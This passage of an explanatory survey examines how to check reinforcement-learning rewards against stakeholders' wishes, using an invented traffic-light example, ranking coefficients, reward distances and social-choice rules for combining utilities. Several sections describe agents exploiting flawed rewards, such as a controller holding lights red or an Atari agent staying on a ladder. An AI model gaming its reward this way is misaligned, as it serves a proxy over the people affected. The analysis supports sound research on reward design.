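The number of stops, which Korecki and colleagues used as a proxy for emissions in their example, is a typical case. An idling car also emits, without adding to the number of stops. Suppose that pulling away emits as much as two minutes of idling, and compare two policies over an hour. One never switches the light and holds 20 cars at red the whole time. The other alternates the light and causes 200 stops of half a minute each.

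| Policy (invented) | Stops | Minutes of idling | Emissions (in minutes of idling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never switch | 20 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Alternate | 200 | 100 | 500 |

Never switching looks ten times better when the reward counts stops, although it causes more than twice the emissions. For a resident who cares only about emissions, its regret is 0 under the stops reward but 700 when measured by actual emissions. If the waiting drivers turned off their engines, never switching would be the cleaner policy. How well stops stand in for emissions therefore depends on engines and drivers' habits, which the reward function does not include.

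### Comparing two rankings

One way to detect such mistakes is to ask stakeholders about outcomes instead of formulas. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, do this with a measure called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is the record of a run, with its states and actions. A stakeholder ranks several trajectories from best to worst, and the researcher ranks the same ones by their return under the reward function. The coefficient is Kendall's tau-b, a version of Kendall's rank correlation that allows for ties:

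$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only by return, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the stakeholder's ranking. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

Suppose a resident ranks four one-hour runs of a traffic light:

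| Run (invented) | Stops | Minutes of waiting | Resident's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 60 | 1 |
| B | 90 | 100 | 2 |
| C | 120 | 90 | 3 |
| D | 20 | 1,200 | 4 |

If the reward is minus the number of stops, D ranks first, then B, with A and C tied for last. Of the six pairs, this ranking puts only B and C in the resident's order, ties A and C, and reverses the other four. The coefficient is therefore (1 − 4)/√(6 × 5), or about −0.55, a clear warning that the reward does not express what the resident wants.

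If the reward instead subtracts 1 for each minute of waiting and 2 for each stop, the total penalties for the runs are 300, 280, 330 and 1,240. Only A and B are then in the wrong order, so the coefficient rises to (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Lowering the penalty per stop to 1 puts all four runs in the resident's order and raises the coefficient to 1.

The method also works for gambles, which are ranked by expected return. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a self-driving car gets a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes one time in ten has an expected return of 4, so it ranks above staying parked. Most people would rank staying parked higher. The coefficient is again 0.67, because five of the six pairs agree. Tau-b gives every pair the same weight, even though the sixth determines whether the car takes the risk.

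Multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the coefficient unchanged. Potential-based shaping, a common way to speed up learning, also leaves it unchanged. The designer chooses a function Φ that rates how promising each state is, then adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a long run, the amount added for arriving in a state cancels the amount subtracted for leaving it, and only −Φ(s₀) remains for the starting state s₀. All returns therefore shift by the same amount, as long as the runs start in the same way. Muslimani and colleagues prove that this condition is both necessary and sufficient. If a stakeholder compares a run that starts on empty roads with one that starts at rush hour, shaping can change the coefficient even though it doesn't change which policy is best.

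### What a perfect coefficient leaves open

At the intersection, any charge per stop between 0.33 and 1.33 gives a coefficient of 1. But suppose a fifth run has 80 stops and 105 minutes of waiting. At 0.4 per stop, its total is 137, which is worse than run A's 108. At 1.3 per stop, its total is 209, which is better than run A's 216. Two reward functions that each have a coefficient of 1 can therefore produce controllers that behave differently.

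A mistake in the reward functions can also go unnoticed because no run in the sample exposes it. With a penalty of 1 per stop and 1 per minute of waiting, a run with 110 stops and 65 minutes of waiting has a total penalty of 175, which is better than run A's 180. But the resident might rank it last after learning that one driver on a side road waited 40 of those minutes. Training makes such mistakes more dangerous because it searches for runs with high returns, including runs unlike any that people have ranked.

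Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking trajectories that differ visibly, such as those from agents partly trained on different rewards. In their small test environment, coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated highly with those from 1,200. Far more can go wrong at a busy intersection, so 12 trajectories may not be enough there.

### Helping practitioners choose and tune rewards

The same paper tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between reward functions. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners worked with a grid world in which an agent looks for food but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The agent's score is the number of steps it spends without hunger. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, with video clips, and then chose between pairs of reward functions. They picked the one that trains better policies 65 per cent of the time when they saw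 only the reward functions, 93 per cent when they also saw the coefficient, and 95 per cent when they saw both the coefficient and a plot of the rankings.

However, the researchers generated the "expert" ranking from the agent's score rather than asking a person, then used the same score to judge which policies were better. The study is good evidence that a coefficient based on a few trajectories can predict which reward will train better in a simple world, but it provides little evidence about stakeholders whose wishes nobody has written down. The researchers also didn't count the time it takes to produce a ranking.

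*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) followed up with a person's judgements and a harder task. Eleven practitioners tuned eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. One of the authors had watched 148 pairs of clips and chosen the better landing in each, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. Everyone could see the returns of both clips under their current weights, but only six participants also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained landers on each participant's final reward.

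Landers touched down on the pad in 63 per cent of trials for participants who saw the coefficient and 20 per cent for the others. Participants who saw the coefficient also reported a 30 per cent lower workload. The difference in landings was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. The five people without the coefficient had a mean landing rate of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.20, which is possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four people's almost never did. If one more person's reward had worked as well, the group's average would have doubled.

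Even with the coefficient, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also had a program learn the reward, by maximising a smooth version of the coefficient:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \tanh\big(\alpha\,(G_1 - G_2)\big)\big]$$

Here G₁ and G₂ are the returns of two trajectories, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 otherwise. As α grows, the formula approaches the original coefficient. Because tanh levels off, a few answers that the model cannot fit have little influence on it. The paper proves that, for very large α, random errors in the answers don't change the best solution if each answer is wrong less than half the time. Systematic errors can break that condition. For example, if viewers consistently prefer clips with flowing traffic because the queue is out of frame, the learned reward will reflect that preference.

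On a simulated hopping robot, rewards learned this way from several people's ratings led to an average return of 1,011, compared with 991 for the standard method. Training on the benchmark's own reward gave 2,540. Failed learning may explain some of that gap, but the raters may also have wanted something other than what the benchmark rewards. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the method learned an aggressive driving style from 118 comparisons, with a weight close to zero on avoiding collisions. The resulting drivers hit other cars more often than drivers trained on the default reward but did not finish in significantly better positions.

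### When a small error causes a large loss

If the true reward is known, one can measure the distance between it and a candidate directly. A distance called EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2021, first removes the effect of shaping by replacing each reward function r with

$$C(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma r(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. If someone adds a shaping term to r, its parts cancel and C stays the same. One then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions:

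$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones, and a correlation of 0.98 gives 0.1. STARC, which Skalse and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a family of distances that also remove shaping, then rescale both rewards to a standard size and measure how far apart they are. The STARC distance bounds regret. If training replaces one policy with another that does at least as well on the candidate reward, the true return may still fall, but by no more than a constant times the STARC distance, as a share of the gap in true return between the best and worst policies. A lower bound of the same form also holds, so when the distance is large, some such replacement lowers the true return substantially.

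Muslimani and colleagues point out that both distances need a ground-truth reward. This isn't available for human stakeholders, but the distances are still useful for testing a learning method in simulation, where the researchers choose the true reward themselves.

How much harm a reward error can do depends on whether it is small everywhere or only on average. Suppose the candidate is within ε of the true reward at every step. The two returns of any policy then differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), and regret is at most twice that, for the same reason as with errors in the weights:

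$$\text{Regret} \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, regret is at most 2. That is modest if rewards lie between 0 and 1, because returns can then reach 100.

A small average error on recorded data gives no such protection. If every stop in recordings of ordinary traffic lights lasts half a minute, each stop causes emissions worth 2.5 minutes of idling, with two minutes for pulling away and half a minute for standing. A penalty of 2.5 per stop then predicts the recorded emissions exactly. For the policy that never switches the lights, however, the same formula predicts emissions worth 50 minutes of idling instead of 1,200. A controller trained on this reward will learn to keep the light permanently red, even though the recordings contain nothing like it.

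### Learning the objectives from comparisons

One can learn reward functions from people's choices instead of writing them and checking them afterwards. In the usual method, a person, called the teacher, watches two short clips and chooses the better one. The probability of choosing each clip is assumed to follow the softmax formula from the first section, with the clips' returns in place of Q-values. A program then adjusts the reward function until these probabilities fit the teacher's choices.

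*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) extends the method to several objectives. Each question comes with a set of preference weights, and the teacher decides which clip is better for someone with those weights. The program learns one reward function per objective. Mu, Luan and Jia prove that if the learned rewards reproduce the teacher's preferences perfectly for clips of any length, a policy that is optimal under those rewards is also optimal for the teacher. The proof assumes that the teacher can answer any such question without contradictions.

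Mu and colleagues got all the answers in their experiments from a scripted teacher, a program that compares clips using the true rewards. They scored the trained policies on the true rewards, using hypervolume and expected utility, but did not compare the learned rewards with the true ones directly. The policies did about as well as ones trained on the true rewards in most benchmark tests, and better in simulations of energy storage and highway driving. But each round of questions required 3,000 answers, one for each combination of 300 pairs of clips and ten sets of weights. A driver would have to answer most of them for imaginary people with other priorities.

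*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) learns a separate reward model for each teacher and then trains a set of policies that trade off between the teachers. Its main experiments also used scripted teachers, but they did measure agreement with those teachers, using the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. The coefficient was 0.856 for a hopping robot, 0.898 for a running one and 0.347 for a robot arm closing a drawer. If there were no ties, about 93, 95 and 67 per cent of pairs were in the right order. The drawer result is not far above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

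A small additional test used two human teachers, both of them authors. One wanted the running robot to go fast and the other wanted calm, low-effort movement. Each compared 200 pairs of clips, which took less than half an hour. The robot took long strides when trained only on the first teacher's answers and moved in a low crouch when trained only on the second's. Adikari and colleagues considered one of the jointly trained policies a balance between the two. The test shows that people can supply enough answers for the method to work, but not how well the result would match the wishes of someone who didn't design it.

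Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, ask each member of a society two kinds of question about a pair of runs: which is better for a particular value, such as safety, and which is better overall. From the answers, the program learns one shared reward function per value and a set of weights for each group of like-minded members. Coherence is the share of answers about single values that the learned rewards reproduce. Representativeness is the share of overall judgements that they reproduce using each member's group weights:

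$$\text{Representativeness} = 1 - \frac{1}{|J|} \sum_{j \in J} d_j$$

J is the set of members, and dⱼ is the share of member j's pairs that the learned reward puts in a different order.

The members were again simulated. The firefighter world had 15 members, with five different sets of weights. The researchers compared their method with Mu and colleagues' and with an older one that learns only from a fixed set of comparisons. The last two columns show how the trained policies scored on the true rewards.

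| Method (firefighters) | Representativeness | Hypervolume | Maximum utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed comparisons | 0.915 | 0.0 | 45.1 |
| Mu and colleagues' method | 0.922 | 35.4 | 0.67 |
| New method | 0.968 | 39.0 | 0.12 |

The first two methods reproduce almost the same share of the members' judgements, but the policies trained on rewards learned from the fixed comparisons are useless. Those rewards fit the runs in the dataset but failed on new runs that arose during training. The other two methods avoid this by collecting new judgements during training, on runs from the policies being learned. Anyone who reports agreement with stakeholders' rankings should therefore say whether any of the ranked runs came from the finished controller.

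In a second environment, with a self-driving car and 28 simulated members, representativeness was 0.908. Coherence was 0.886 for achievement and 0.883 for safety, but only 0.748 for comfort. The members' answers all came from the same underlying reward functions, so the members agreed by construction on what safety and comfort mean. Real passengers may disagree about, for example, whether hard braking is unsafe or merely uncomfortable, and no choice of weights would resolve that.

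Some of the same researchers study individuals instead of groups in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026). One test uses simulated drivers choosing routes through a road network. The values in that test are correlated, which makes each driver's weights harder to recover.

### Means mistaken for ends

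The softmax formula assumes that people judge a clip only by what happens in it, but they may also judge it by what they expect to happen next. Someone watching five-second clips of traffic might prefer one in which the light has just turned green for a long queue, even though nobody has moved yet, because the queue is about to clear. A program that fits the formula to this choice will learn to reward a long queue at a light that has just turned green. A controller could then collect that reward repeatedly by turning the light green briefly, without ever letting the queue clear.

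Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse this mistake. In their model, a person values a clip at the sum of its rewards plus the value of its final state, V(s_T), which reflects the rewards still to come:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t) + V(s_T)$$

The standard learning method assumes that people use only the first part. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each comparison is between single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

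Their main example has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, the instrumental goal gives −1, and the terminal goal gives a large positive reward. An agent that tries to leave the common state has only a small probability of succeeding at each step. If it succeeds, it reaches the instrumental goal, where it can stay or move on to the terminal goal. After the terminal goal, it returns to the common state.

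Suppose the chance of leaving the common state at each step is 1 per cent and the terminal goal is worth 20. An agent that always moves on takes 102 steps per round on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the learned reward for the instrumental goal is 0.2, a hundredth of the terminal goal's, instead of the true −1, because people like to see the agent get there. A full round then earns 20.2, or about 0.198 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 0.2 per step. The best policy under the learned reward is therefore to stay there forever, which earns −1 per step under the true reward, the worst possible result.

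Marklund and colleagues prove a general version for this environment. They call a learned reward conflated to degree β if, after shifting and rescaling, it equals (1 − β)r + βV. However small β is, the worst outcome follows if the terminal goal is valuable enough and rare enough. This happens because the agent can reach the truly rewarding state only occasionally but can stay indefinitely in a state that merely leads to it. Similarly, a traffic light can clear a queue only once but can keep it waiting indefinitely.

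Rewarding progress is not always harmful. Potential-based shaping also uses a rating of how promising each state is, but it rewards the agent for entering a promising state and penalizes it for leaving, so the agent gains nothing by going in circles. With the conflated reward, the agent receives a reward for every step it spends in a promising state.

The problem has appeared in practice. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues in which agents learned Atari games from human feedback. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder to get a key, but the learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their exact definition of conflation is probably too strict for real cases like this one, and they have not extended the theorem beyond the three-state example.

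Asking people to rank whole runs instead of short clips would help, because a viewer who sees an agent spend an hour at the top of a ladder will not mistake that for progress. But this works only if the runs they rank include one like that. The most reliable way to include one is to train a controller on the learned reward and show stakeholders recordings of what it does.

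## How should the measure treat stakeholders who disagree?

People can want different things from the same traffic light, even when every reward function is correct. A single alignment score then requires a rule for combining their utilities, and at the invented intersection, the choice of rule determines which policy scores best.

As before, groups 1 and 2 have utilities of 0.62 and 0.68 under the mixed policy, 0.80 and 0.20 under never switching, and 0.20 and 0.80 under constant switching. If p is group 1's share of the drivers, the average utilities are

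$$\text{never: } 0.2 + 0.6p \qquad \text{mixed: } 0.68 - 0.06p \qquad \text{constant: } 0.8 - 0.6p$$

Never switching therefore beats the mixed policy when group 1 makes up more than about 73 per cent of drivers, and constant switching beats it when group 1 makes up less than about 22 per cent. If we instead judge each policy by its largest regret for either group, the mixed policy is best whatever the groups' shares. Its largest regret is 0.18, compared with 0.60 for each of the other two.

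| Rule (invented example) | Constant switching wins | Mixed policy wins | Never switching wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on policies | Group 1 below 50% | Never | Group 1 above 50% |
| Average utility | Below 22% | 22–73% | Above 73% |
| Product of all drivers' utilities | Below 13% | 13–83% | Above 83% |
| Utility of the worse-off group | Never | Always | Never |
| Largest regret | Never | Always | Never |

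If 80 per cent of drivers belong to group 1, a vote or an average favours permanent green, while the other three rules favour the mixed policy.

### The case for a weighted average

The best-known argument for adding up utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published it in 1955. He assumed that each person ranks gambles by expected utility, that society does too, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. He proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

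$$U = c + \sum_i a_i u_i$$

The indifference condition means that U can depend only on the list of individual expected utilities. A half-and-half gamble between two outcomes lies halfway between them in expected utility, both for each person and for society. A function that preserves all such mixtures is linear. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that when the assumptions nearly hold, society's utility is still close to a weighted sum.

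A coin toss between the two extreme policies shows what the theorem rules out. Each group's expected utility from the toss is 0.50. Someone who applies the worst-off rule to expected utilities values the toss at 0.50 but each result at 0.20, which is impossible for an expected-utility maximiser. If they instead apply the rule to each result and then take the expectation, they value the toss at 0.20 and so prefer a policy that gives both groups 0.50 for certain, even though both groups are indifferent between that policy and the toss.

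One can reply that society should care how the toss turns out. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning: an ethical perspective* (Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, 2024) describes a delivery company with two large clients. A controller that picks one client at random for each run treats them equally on average, but in every run one of them gets nothing and may cancel its contract. The weighted sum is no higher for a controller that avoids this unless the clients' own utilities already reflect it.

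Harsanyi's theorem also does not determine the weights. When group 1 makes up half the drivers, the theorem allows both weights of 0.5 and 0.5, which favour the mixed policy, and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, which favour never switching. *Measure of Morality* (2025) adds an impartiality condition, under which society is indifferent when people swap utility levels. This makes the weights equal, but swapping levels makes sense only if a utility of 0.6 means the same for one person as for another.

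### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Whether utility can be meaningfully compared between people is an old dispute. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 view that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", which Harsanyi argued against. A person's choices between gambles determine their utility except for its zero and its unit, which can be set arbitrarily. Doubling the utilities of everyone in group 2 therefore leaves their choices the same but doubles their influence on the sum. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) concludes that no theorem of Harsanyi's type can guarantee equal weights without giving the scale of utility a meaning of its own. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) derives equal weights by adding further axioms.

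Giving up comparisons between people also has drawbacks. Arrow proved that if a rule uses only people's rankings of three or more options, it can't satisfy three modest conditions at once. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), which applies this theory to control engineering, lists them: society prefers whatever everyone prefers, its ranking of two options doesn't depend on a third, and no single person dictates the result. Rankings also omit how much each group gains or loses. If group 1 has 51 per cent of the drivers, a majority vote chooses never switching, which gives group 1 only 0.18 more than the mixed policy does and gives group 2 0.48 less.

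In practice, designers choose a common scale by convention, and their choice can change which policy wins. The table above uses the same rescaled scores for both groups. Suppose instead that each group's utility is set to 0 for the randomly switching light from the section on regret and 1 for the group's favourite policy. One unit on the new scale then equals 0.44 units on the old scale for group 1 and 0.26 for group 2, so group 2's gains and losses count for more. Never switching now wins only if at least 82 per cent of drivers are in group 1, up from 73 per cent, and constant switching wins if less than 33 per cent are, up from 22 per cent.

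Averaging preference weights raises the same problem. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* scales each stakeholder's weight vector to Euclidean length 1 before averaging. It also mentions the option of making each stakeholder's weights sum to 1. Suppose one driver has weights of (1, 0) for stops and waits and another has (0.3, 0.7). If each driver's weights sum to 1, the average is (0.65, 0.35), for which never switching is best. If each vector has length 1, the second driver's weights become (0.39, 0.92) and the average is proportional to (0.60, 0.40), for which the mixed policy is best.

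Measuring everyone's loss in minutes of delay would avoid arbitrary units. It would still involve a comparison between people, since it assumes that a minute matters as much to a commuter as to someone driving to a hospital, but the comparison would at least be visible.

### Rules that favour people who are badly off

The worst-off rule scores a policy by the lowest utility anyone gets. Its usual defence comes from the philosopher John Rawls. It is appealing at an intersection because a policy can't score well by keeping a few drivers waiting indefinitely for the convenience of the majority. But the rule doesn't account for how many people are better off, so it ranks a policy that gives everybody 0.31 above one that gives 99 drivers 0.80 and one driver 0.30. Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz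 Dominance*, object that it often produces solutions that are inefficient for users.

A softer rule is the generalised Gini function, which Vamplew and colleagues describe as an option for controllers with many stakeholders. One sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and gives the lower ones at least as much weight:

$$GGF = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, u_{(i)}, \qquad w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots \ge w_n$$

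Equal weights give the average, and putting all the weight on the first entry gives the worst-off rule. Any particular set of weights in between is hard to justify.

Michailidis and colleagues avoid choosing one by using Lorenz dominance, a test that economists developed to compare income distributions. The Lorenz vector contains the lowest utility, then the sum of the two lowest, and so on up to the total:

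$$L(u) = \big(u_{(1)},\; u_{(1)}+u_{(2)},\; \dots,\; u_{(1)}+\dots+u_{(n)}\big)$$

One policy Lorenz-dominates another if its Lorenz vector is at least as high in every entry and higher in at least one. In their example, moving 3 units from the better-off side turns (8, 0) into (5, 3). The Lorenz vector rises from (0, 8) to (3, 8), so the second distribution is better although the total is unchanged. The test is equivalent to checking every generalised Gini function at once, because

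$$\sum_i w_i u_{(i)} = \sum_i (w_i - w_{i+1})\, L_i, \qquad w_{n+1} = 0$$

and none of the differences between weights is negative.

With two equal groups at the intersection, the mixed policy has a Lorenz vector of (0.62, 1.30) and each extreme policy has (0.20, 1.00), so the mixed policy dominates both. With unequal groups, the vector needs an entry for each driver, and the mixed policy dominates both extremes only when group 1 has between 22 and 73 per cent of the drivers. Outside this range, one extreme policy has a higher average than the mixed policy but leaves its losers worse off, so neither policy dominates, and a city still has to choose between them. The test also assumes that a unit of utility is equivalent across groups.

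Michailidis and colleagues let a decision-maker relax the Lorenz test with a number λ between 0 and 1, which blends the Lorenz vector with the sorted utilities themselves. At λ = 0 it is the ordinary Lorenz test. At λ = 1 it compares only the sorted utilities, ignoring who gets which, so (4, 2) beats (1, 3) because it sorts to (2, 4). With two equal groups, the mixed policy dominates never switching as long as λ is below about 0.71. They tested the approach on planning transport networks in Xi'an and Amsterdam, where objectives can represent different groups of residents. It scaled to many objectives better than common alternatives, partly because a Lorenz test usually leaves far fewer policies to learn than the Pareto front does.

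The Nash product, which Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura introduced as a social welfare function in 1979, multiplies utilities instead of adding them. With n people, one usually takes the nth root:

$$NSW = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} u_i\Big)^{1/n}$$

Vamplew and colleagues report, in favour of the product of utilities, that its ranking of policies doesn't depend on the units used for each person's utility. Multiplying one driver's utilities by ten multiplies every policy's product by ten, so the ranking stays the same. The product is also small when anyone's utility is near zero, which is why never switching needs 83 per cent of the drivers to favour it under this rule.

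The product of utilities depends heavily on where zero is set. If zero is each group's worst available policy, both extreme policies have a product of 0, and the mixed policy scores highest even if 99 per cent of drivers are in group 1. If penalties make utilities negative, a worse outcome can score higher. Two drivers with utilities of −10 each have a product of 100, while two with −1 each have a product of 1.

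A different weakness of largest regret is that a policy nobody would choose can change the ranking of the others. Suppose a compromise policy scores 0.68 on stops and 0.57 on waits. Its largest regret is 0.21, so the mixed policy is better, at 0.18. Now an engineer finds a policy that scores 1 on stops and 0.2 on waits. This policy is a poor choice because its regret for group 2 is 0.44, but it raises the best score available to group 1 to 0.84. The mixed policy's largest regret rises to 0.22 while the compromise's stays at 0.21, so the compromise now ranks higher.

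### Reporting one figure per group

Each rule has a serious objection, so there is a good case for publishing the groups' utilities before combining them. A reader can calculate the average, the minimum or the product from utilities of 0.62 and 0.68, but can't recover those two figures from their average of 0.65. A policy that scores 0.9 on stops and 0.4 on waits also averages 0.65 across two equal groups, but its utility is 0.80 for group 1 and only 0.50 for group 2.

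Separate figures also make it harder for a designer to choose a rule after seeing which one makes the controller look best, and they protect minorities. Vamplew and colleagues warn that a joint utility function fixed in advance may represent only the population's average preferences. As an alternative, they consider letting stakeholders choose among learned policies by consultation or vote, but this takes time and voting systems have known limits.

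Even with separate figures, somebody has to decide how finely to divide the population, because each group's figure is itself an average. Group 1 could have a utility of 0.62 while its drivers on a side road get 0.10. A city can hide a loss by putting the people affected into a large enough group.

### Measuring conflict in a population

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, take a different approach and measure how much a population disagrees. They adapt a model of public controversy. In each problem area, every agent has one goal and a weight from 0 to 1 for how much the area matters to it. Each pair of goals has a conflict value c, from 0 for compatible goals to 1 for goals that exclude each other. Misalignment in the area is the average conflict over all pairs of different agents, multiplied by the geometric mean of the pair's weights:

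$$M = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{a \ne b} c(g_a, g_b)\,\sqrt{w_a w_b}$$

If all weights are 1, M is the probability that two randomly chosen agents have incompatible goals. The overall score is the average of M over the problem areas.

The shopping example has three agents: a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system. For groceries, every pair of goals has a conflict value of 0.1, and the agents' weights are 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The three pairs contribute 0.085, 0.089 and 0.095, which average to a misalignment of 0.09. For household goods, the customer's goal is to avoid impulse buying and the recommender's is to maximise the bill. These goals have a conflict value of 0.9, and misalignment is 0.42. The overall score is 0.26.

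Suppose five drivers at a traffic light want fewer stops and five want shorter waits, the two goals are incompatible, and all weights are 1. Of the 45 pairs of drivers, 25 conflict, so M is 0.56. Kierans and colleagues show that when a population is split evenly among G such goals, M approaches (G − 1)/G as the population grows, which is 0.5 here. M can be slightly higher in small populations because nobody is paired with themselves.

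Adding the light as an eleventh agent whose only goal is fewer stops gives 55 pairs and 30 conflicts, so M falls to 0.55. The population appears slightly better aligned, even though the light ignores what half the drivers want. Most of the score comes from disagreement among the drivers, which the light didn't cause. With 1,000 drivers, only 0.2 per cent of pairs would include the light.

Judging the controller requires comparing the average conflict in the pairs that include it with the lowest average conflict it could achieve. The one-sided light conflicts with half the drivers, so its average conflict is 0.5. If the best alternative is a compromise goal that has a conflict of 0.3 with each driver, then 0.3 is unavoidable, given what the drivers want and what the light can do. The other 0.2 is the controller's failure, which is again regret, but measured in conflict instead of utility.

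Another problem is that the formula multiplies the weights, so if a controller gives an area a weight of 0, the measured conflict there is zero, even with people who care about it intensely. Kierans and colleagues' example of self-driving cars and pedestrians shows a milder version of this. They take the car's weights for eight kinds of traffic event from the penalties in a driving benchmark, estimate the pedestrians' weights, and find low misalignment at almost all times, even when the goals conflict completely. For a large, evenly split population, the formula gives about 0.35 for collisions with pedestrians, but averaging this with areas such as keeping an appropriate speed lowers it to about 0.11.

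Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that their model describes a single moment and leaves out power relations between agents. Both limitations matter at an intersection, where the drivers change every few seconds and one agent controls the light.

### An electorate that changes

Only drivers on the incoming lanes vote, so the electorate in the 2023 experiment changed at nearly every decision. When few drivers vote, the result can vary widely by chance. If five cars are approaching and each driver is equally likely to favour either objective, at least four of the five agree 37.5 per cent of the time. Proportional voting then gives one objective a weight of 0.8 or more, although the population is evenly split.

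Drivers who wait longer also get more votes, because the light polls drivers every five seconds. Someone who waits two minutes votes 24 times, while someone who crosses in ten seconds votes twice. With five drivers of each kind, those who wait two minutes cast 92 per cent of the votes. This may be a useful correction, because it gives more say to the drivers the light serves badly. But a controller can then follow the votes closely without serving all drivers equally. The measure's definition has to state whether it counts votes or people, and whether it includes people who never vote, such as pedestrians.

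Drivers may also change their minds after being held at red, a possibility that Korecki and colleagues leave to future work. Suppose a driver arrives with group 1's weights and leaves with group 2's. Never switching then scores well on the first set of weights and badly on the second, while the mixed policy scores tolerably well on both. Scoring a policy by drivers' preferences both before and after the crossing at least shows when the result depends on when drivers are asked.

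### Stakeholders with different beliefs

People who share a controller may also disagree about facts. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticizes the use of Harsanyi's theorem to justify adding up preferences in AI, and notes that the theorem requires common beliefs. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) show what goes wrong when beliefs differ.

In one example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is green. Splitting it gives each of them 20. But suppose the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27 based on their own beliefs, so both prefer this arrangement, even though neither cares about the colour.

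A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities after seeing the cake can't do this. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, it splits the cake whatever its colour. Critch and Russell prove that every robot of this kind is worse than the bet for at least one of the two.

They show that a policy is Pareto-optimal, by each person's own beliefs, exactly when it maximises a weighted sum of the utilities that the two expect at the start. One can split this sum by what the robot might observe, o:

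$$\sum_{o} \Big( w_1 P_1(o)\,\mathbb{E}_1[U_1 \mid o] + w_2 P_2(o)\,\mathbb{E}_2[U_2 \mid o] \Big)$$

Once the robot has seen o, only the term for o matters, and person j's effective weight in that term is wⱼPⱼ(o). If the starting weights are equal, seeing a red cake makes the ratio of effective weights 0.9 to 0.1 in Alice's favour. Over a long run, priority keeps shifting towards whoever predicted the observations better. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) states this as two rules. The machine should use each person's own beliefs when estimating that person's utility, and it should shift priority in proportion to how well those beliefs predict what it observes. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) extends the result.

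A test that compares such a controller with one fixed weighted sum would count the shift as an error. But whether the shift helps depends on how accurate the beliefs behind it are. If red and green are equally likely, the bet gives Alice and Bob 15 each on average, less than the 20 they would get from sharing. Critch and Russell assume that the two already know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which excludes disagreements that a conversation would settle. A further objection for a public traffic light is that residents who forecast traffic badly would lose priority, though their time matters as much as anyone's.

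Korecki and colleagues say their reward builds on this paper, but their weights change with who is voting and what those voters want, not with anyone's forecasts. The theorem therefore doesn't show that their controller is Pareto-optimal.

### Strategic votes

If votes determine the weights, people may have a reason to misreport what they want. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that any deterministic voting rule with three or more possible outcomes either lets one person dictate the result or sometimes rewards a dishonest vote. Suppose four drivers want fewer stops, three want shorter waits and three want priority for buses, and the objective with the most votes wins. If the bus supporters prefer short waits to few stops, they do better by voting for short waits, which then win by six to four. Measuring alignment against these votes would leave out the support for bus priority.

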